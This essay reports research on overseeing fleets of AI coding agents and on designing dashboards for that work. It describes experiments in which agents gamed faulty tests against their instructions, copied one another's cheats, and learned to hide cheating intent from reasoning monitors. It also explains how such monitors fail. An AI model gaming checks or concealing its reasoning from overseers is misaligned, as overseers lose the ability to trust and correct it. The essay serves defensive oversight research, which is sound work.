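These figures may not apply directly to working programmers. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different people, and those who got through more than 50 requests may have been quick to click from the start. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to let an automated check approve most actions by default, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

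Experienced users seem to oversee agents differently from new users. In a separate Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code, reported by Blockchain News, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and by their 750th session users did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as interrupting more when something seems unusual.

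That could be a sensible division of attention, with less effort spent on routine approvals and more on moments that look wrong. Another explanation is that people who approve every step have less need to interrupt the agent, because they can stop it by refusing. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also reproduces Anthropic's caution that part of the move to automatic approval may simply be people changing the default settings to suit themselves. Each interruption shows that somebody was watching at that moment, but nobody can calculate a miss rate from the number of interruptions without knowing how many actions users should have stopped.

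## Designing an oversight dashboard for AI systems

A programmer who approves one agent's requests can read that agent's log. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a later stage of AI adoption in which people run hundreds or thousands of agents and "monitor by exception". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote this description and warn that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human review. Overseers of that many agents have to rely on a dashboard for most of what they know about them.

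### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, education and policing. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to provide interface tools that let people oversee these systems effectively. Each system must enable its overseers to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

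These rules do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the first date from 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A large fleet of coding agents is not automatically high-risk, because the category depends on what people use the AI for.

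It is hard to check whether overseers are aware of automation bias, and awareness may not help them much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily address the oversight requirement. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on developers and neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. The programmers who missed most of the silent defects in an agent's code had all been warned that the automatic checks were basic.

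The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives more specific advice in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), though it doesn't present this as a legal interpretation. It recommends clear displays that neither overload people nor oversimplify. It also warns that even a screen's colours can lead people to accept a decision too hastily, as the green ticks in the Microsoft study may have done.

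The EDPS also warns that explanations can create false confidence. In one experiment it cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described in short case histories. They chose less accurately when software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited but easily understood explanation.

### What overseers wanted from an interface

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that marked student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Most began by grading the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, an approach they later described as inefficient and frustrating.

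The participants then designed better interfaces on paper, in four groups of three. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers because they encouraged people to regrade everything. All four added ways to sort or group the answers so that an overseer could focus on the most important ones. Their suggested categories included answers with full or zero marks, answers from students just below the pass mark, and answers the AI graded with low confidence.

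Each of these filters could hide a different kind of error. Sorting by the AI's confidence, for example, puts its most confident mistakes at the bottom of the list. Overseers' preferences can also hide errors. One participant felt bad about lowering students' marks, while another found it satisfying to save students from failing unfairly. If most overseers felt the same way, they might catch marks that were too low and miss those that were too high. The researchers did not test whether the paper designs helped anyone find more errors.

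*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course's 159 students used an AI learning assistant, and each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference.

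In week 9 the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, message students, and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier feedback to change the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

Tutors liked the filter because it let them choose the most interesting conversations. Some used the messages to deal with a particular mistake directly, and one saved conversations to discuss with colleagues. The tutors were still unsure whether their feedback mattered, since the researchers had used it to change the assistant only once.

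The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can reveal such disagreements but can't settle them. Someone in charge has to decide what counts as an error before anyone can calculate a miss rate.

The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study examined their experience of the work, not how many errors they caught. Their favourite feature could even make them miss more errors if interesting conversations aren't the ones that contain them.

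### A fleet of 256 agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a realistic problem for a dashboard to reveal. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer to pass the test, although its instructions forbade this.

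In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and let each agent see the code of six neighbours. Each network included one agent planted to always cheat and 64 planted to always submit honest code. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the overall share of agents that cheated rose to 30 percent within a few rounds. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, so copying doesn't explain every case.

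Suppose a company has 256 agents in 16 teams of 16, and agents can read only their own team's work. Cheating has begun in two teams. At Vaid's rates, about 14 of the 32 agents in those teams would cheat, along with about 4 of the other 224. The company-wide rate would be 18 out of 256, or 7 percent. It would be the same if the 18 cheating agents were spread across the teams, about one in each.

An overseer might well accept 7 percent as normal. That was the share of agents who cheated when working alone in another of Vaid's experiments. But the rate in the two affected teams is 44 percent, and the overseer needs to find those teams before other teams read their work.

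### The most unusual team beside the average

The simplest improvement is to show the worst team's rate next to the fleet average, which in the example would be 44 percent beside 7 percent. Vaid's comparison of agents with and without a cheating neighbour is good evidence that this kind of failure can cluster.

Checking each team separately produces more false alarms, because small teams vary by chance. Suppose nothing unusual is happening and each agent has an independent 2 percent chance of cheating. A given team has about a 4 percent chance of containing at least two cheats, but the chance that at least one of the 16 teams does is 48 percent, so an alarm set at two cheats would go off in almost half of all checks. Setting it at three would reduce this to about 6 percent and still catch more than 99 percent of teams whose true cheating rate is 44 percent. However, it would miss a team in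 which only one or two agents had started cheating.

The grouping also has to match how the failure spreads. When Vaid's networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A display that combined both problems would have diluted the first problem's high cheating rate. Grouping by more variables, such as task, model or time of day, would reveal more kinds of cluster but also produce more false alarms.

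A bigger difficulty is that a real dashboard can't count cheats directly. Nobody knows in advance that a test is faulty, so the company would probably display the share of submissions that pass. In Vaid's experiment, correct code failed and cheating code passed, so the two cheating teams would have the highest pass rates in the fleet, and an overseer looking for the worst team would investigate an honest one. The dashboard should therefore highlight teams with unusually high or low pass rates.

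### A residual and a comparison group

A dashboard can show a residual for each team, which is the number of passes it has minus the number expected from the rest of the company's rate. The Q statistic measures departures from expected behavior in a chemical plant in much the same way. If agents outside a team of 16 pass the problem 2 percent of the time, the team should have about 0.3 passes. If it has seven, its residual is 6.7.

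This comparison stops working if cheating spreads throughout the fleet, because the expected figure rises too. One solution is to run a few agents on the same problems without showing them other agents' work. Vaid's results suggest that their cheating rate would stay low. Among agents who saw no previous submissions, none of 155 in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 in teams of 256 did. Sixteen isolated agents would add about 6 percent to the cost of running the fleet.

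Examining the isolated agents would not reveal a problem they shared with all the others, such as a badly worded instruction. A large residual also does not prove misconduct, since a team that had found a better method would have one too.

Agents' own reports could help overseers. In Vaid's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted in 84 cases, and it reported the faulty test every time. If some agents report that correct code can't pass a test while others pass it, the overseer has a specific contradiction to investigate. But this depends on which models are in the fleet, since most of the other models Vaid tested often copied the cheat.

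### Raw cases, drill-down and a list of gaps

Every reading so far depends on what someone chose to measure. Overseers can notice other things by opening raw cases at random. At ten minutes per case, an overseer with four hours a day can open only 24 cases, perhaps 14 that the dashboard flagged, 8 chosen at random and 2 with planted failures. If 18 of 256 agents cheated, the eight random cases would have about a 45 percent chance of including at least one of them.

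The software should choose these cases, because overseers who choose for themselves may prefer the interesting ones, as the tutors did. It could also hide each case's suspicion score until the overseer has made a judgement. The EDPS notes that asking people to decide before they see a system's recommendation can reduce automation bias. It also points out that harm may already have happened by the time someone reviews a case, and that sampling doesn't protect people whose cases aren't in the sample. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high.

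An overseer who sees an unusual team still doesn't know what went wrong, so clicking on the team should show which agents read whose work, in chronological order, and then the code itself. This could lead the overseer to the first cheat. A search for copied text might not, because in the experiment where Vaid checked this, every agent that cheated had written original code. The VibeTrace study supports this kind of drill-down, at least for visible errors. To provide it, the company would have to store a record of everything each agent read.

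The dashboard should also list what it doesn't measure. The list should include specific gaps and what an overseer could do about them, because general warnings have a poor record. For example, a note beside the pass rate could read "Nobody has checked whether these tests are correct" and link to the tests. The best evidence for this approach comes from the Microsoft study, where a list of requirements and assumptions was successful, although the study was small. If the list never changes, overseers will probably stop reading it.

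### Planted failures and a record of misses

Designers can plant failures to test whether overseers notice what is on the screen, as airports do with planted images in X-ray screening. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal, oversight red-teaming, in which an organisation directs an AI to sabotage research and checks whether its oversight systems catch the sabotage. They note that the proposal focuses on automated systems rather than on what the people involved understand.

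The company should make a planted failure appear only on the overseer's screen, just as a planted gun appears on the X-ray and not in the bag. If it puts a fake cheat into the work that AI agents share, real agents may copy it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw one still cheated.

If ten overseers were each shown two planted failures a day, the team would get 100 in a five-day week, enough to estimate roughly how often it misses the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.

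A log of past misses can include kinds of failure that nobody planted. Whenever a real failure comes to light, the company records whether an overseer had seen it, what the dashboard showed at the time and how long the failure lasted. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal to analyse defects by how severe they were, how much review they received and how long people took to find them. Showing overseers their own entries could help them improve, since programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. The tutors who received comments on their feedback valued the comments, and one wanted them more often.

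The log will always be incomplete, because it contains only the misses that somebody discovered. If managers use it to assign blame, people could start hiding mistakes or flagging everything. The EDPS advises organisations to ask why the system allowed a miss, including whether there were too many alerts, before blaming the person on duty.

### Acting on what the dashboard shows

Article 14 requires a way to override or stop the system, but the overseer of a fleet may also have to deal with what other agents have already read. In one experiment, adding a line to say that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent, so most agents still copied the cheat.

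Acting before a cheat was marked as accepted worked better than acting afterwards. After an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents cheated if nobody had labelled the earlier cheat as accepted, compared with 82 percent if the record showed it as accepted. An overseer should therefore be able to pause acceptance for a whole team while investigating. Pausing would delay honest work, so the false-alarm rate matters even when each investigation is short.

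Vaid suggests testing whether removing a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop it from spreading. If it did, a dashboard could let overseers hide suspect work from other agents while keeping a copy for the investigation.

### When a reading becomes a target

A dashboard reading can lose its value once agents or people have a reason to improve it. Vaid found that a single sentence could lead agents to cheat. When lone agents were told that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams that were not told this and saw no earlier work, 4 of 68 agents cheated. The pass rate had become a goal, and some agents reached it without solving the problem.

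People respond to targets too. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian system that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but management set targets for the number issued, and many employees processed them without a proper check. A company that rewards overseers for clearing alerts quickly could create the same problem.

One defence is to use different measures for accepting work and for monitoring it. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests hidden from the agents. But the hidden tests have to cover the right cases. Suppose a visible test wrongly requires a bill of $25 for a $20 order. An agent could write code that returns $25 for that order and the correct total for every other order. The code would pass hidden tests of any other order. Only a test that checks for $20 on the original order would expose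 the cheat.

The company also needs to avoid training agents on the readings it uses to monitor them. If it rewards a low suspicion score, agents may learn to look less suspicious without behaving any better. Keeping these readings out of training means giving up a convenient way to improve the agents.

### When the reasoning stops revealing the problem

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search it for signs of cheating. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which this worked for coding agents. The researchers then included the monitor's verdict in the training reward. Under strong training, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intention.

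Avoiding that kind of training may not be enough. Vaid also cites 2026 research by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, in which penalising only a model's final actions led it to hide its cheating, including on tasks it had not seen in training. Written reasoning can also omit what caused a model's behaviour, even without deliberate concealment.

An overseer can be misled when agents' reasoning reveals less of their cheating, because the monitor will raise fewer alerts. Suppose agents cheat 100 times a month, and their reasoning reveals 80 of the cheats in January but only 30 in June. Alerts fall by more than half, and the dashboard seems to show a large improvement, although the agents are cheating as often as before.

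The company could detect this by finding cheats with another method, such as hidden tests, and recording how many of them the reasoning revealed. The dashboard would show that share, 80 percent in January and 30 percent in June, beside the number of alerts. The company could collect known cheats by running isolated copies of agents on problems with faulty tests, like those Vaid used. This would take extra computing time, and agents might behave differently on such problems than in their ordinary work.

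### Comparing dashboards on failures nobody expects

Evidence from other fields supports several of these features, but no published experiment has tested them together on people overseeing a fleet of AI agents. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues suggest measuring how well people detect and override errors and comparing different interfaces. Researchers could do this by recording a real fleet, inserting failures into copies of the recordings, and replaying them, so that every overseer would see the same events and no working agent would be exposed to the inserted failures.

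The researchers would randomly assign overseers to one of three displays: ordinary logs with a simple alert, a dashboard with only fleet averages, or the full dashboard. They would include the simple alert because a dashboard, like the anaesthesia monitor, might do no better than a simple alarm.

The dashboard's designers would know some of the failures in advance. A separate team would invent others and keep them secret until the design was final. These might include a cluster of cheats, a single agent that leaks data, a skipped safety check that leaves no record, and a fault that affects every agent at once. Some recordings would contain no failure, so that researchers could measure false alarms.

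In a test of the dashboard, overseers would know that something might go wrong, as they would in a real job, but not what or when. They would also have other work to do, and the failure would come after a long period of normal operation. Without these conditions, the test could miss the effects of automation complacency.

At the end of each session, the overseers would report anything they thought had gone wrong and how sure they were. The researchers would record the share of failures the overseers caught, the share of normal sessions they flagged, the time they took and their confidence when they were wrong. The researchers could also ask overseers to explain, without help from an AI, what the agents had done, as Bodkin and colleagues propose for staff at AI companies. If an overseer missed a failure, an expert with unlimited time would examine the same display to see whether it contained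 enough evidence to detect the failure.

A test of whether people catch more failures with one dashboard than another would need many more people than most existing studies. If people caught 50 percent of failures with one dashboard and 70 percent with the other, researchers would need about 93 overseers per dashboard, each seeing one failure, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Showing each person several failures would reduce the number of people needed, but the later failures would be less surprising.

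The results might look like this:

| Measure | Averages only | Full dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of known kinds caught | 60% | 85% |
| Failures of unseen kinds caught | 40% | 42% |
| Normal sessions flagged | 10% | 15% |
| Average time to catch a failure | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Confidence after missing a failure (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 5.5 |

In this invented example, a developer who tested the full dashboard only on known failures would report a large improvement. But the dashboard hardly helps overseers catch new kinds of failure, and those who miss them feel more confident that nothing is wrong. A company could reasonably adopt it for known failures, as long as it didn't cut back on random checks because overseers felt safer.
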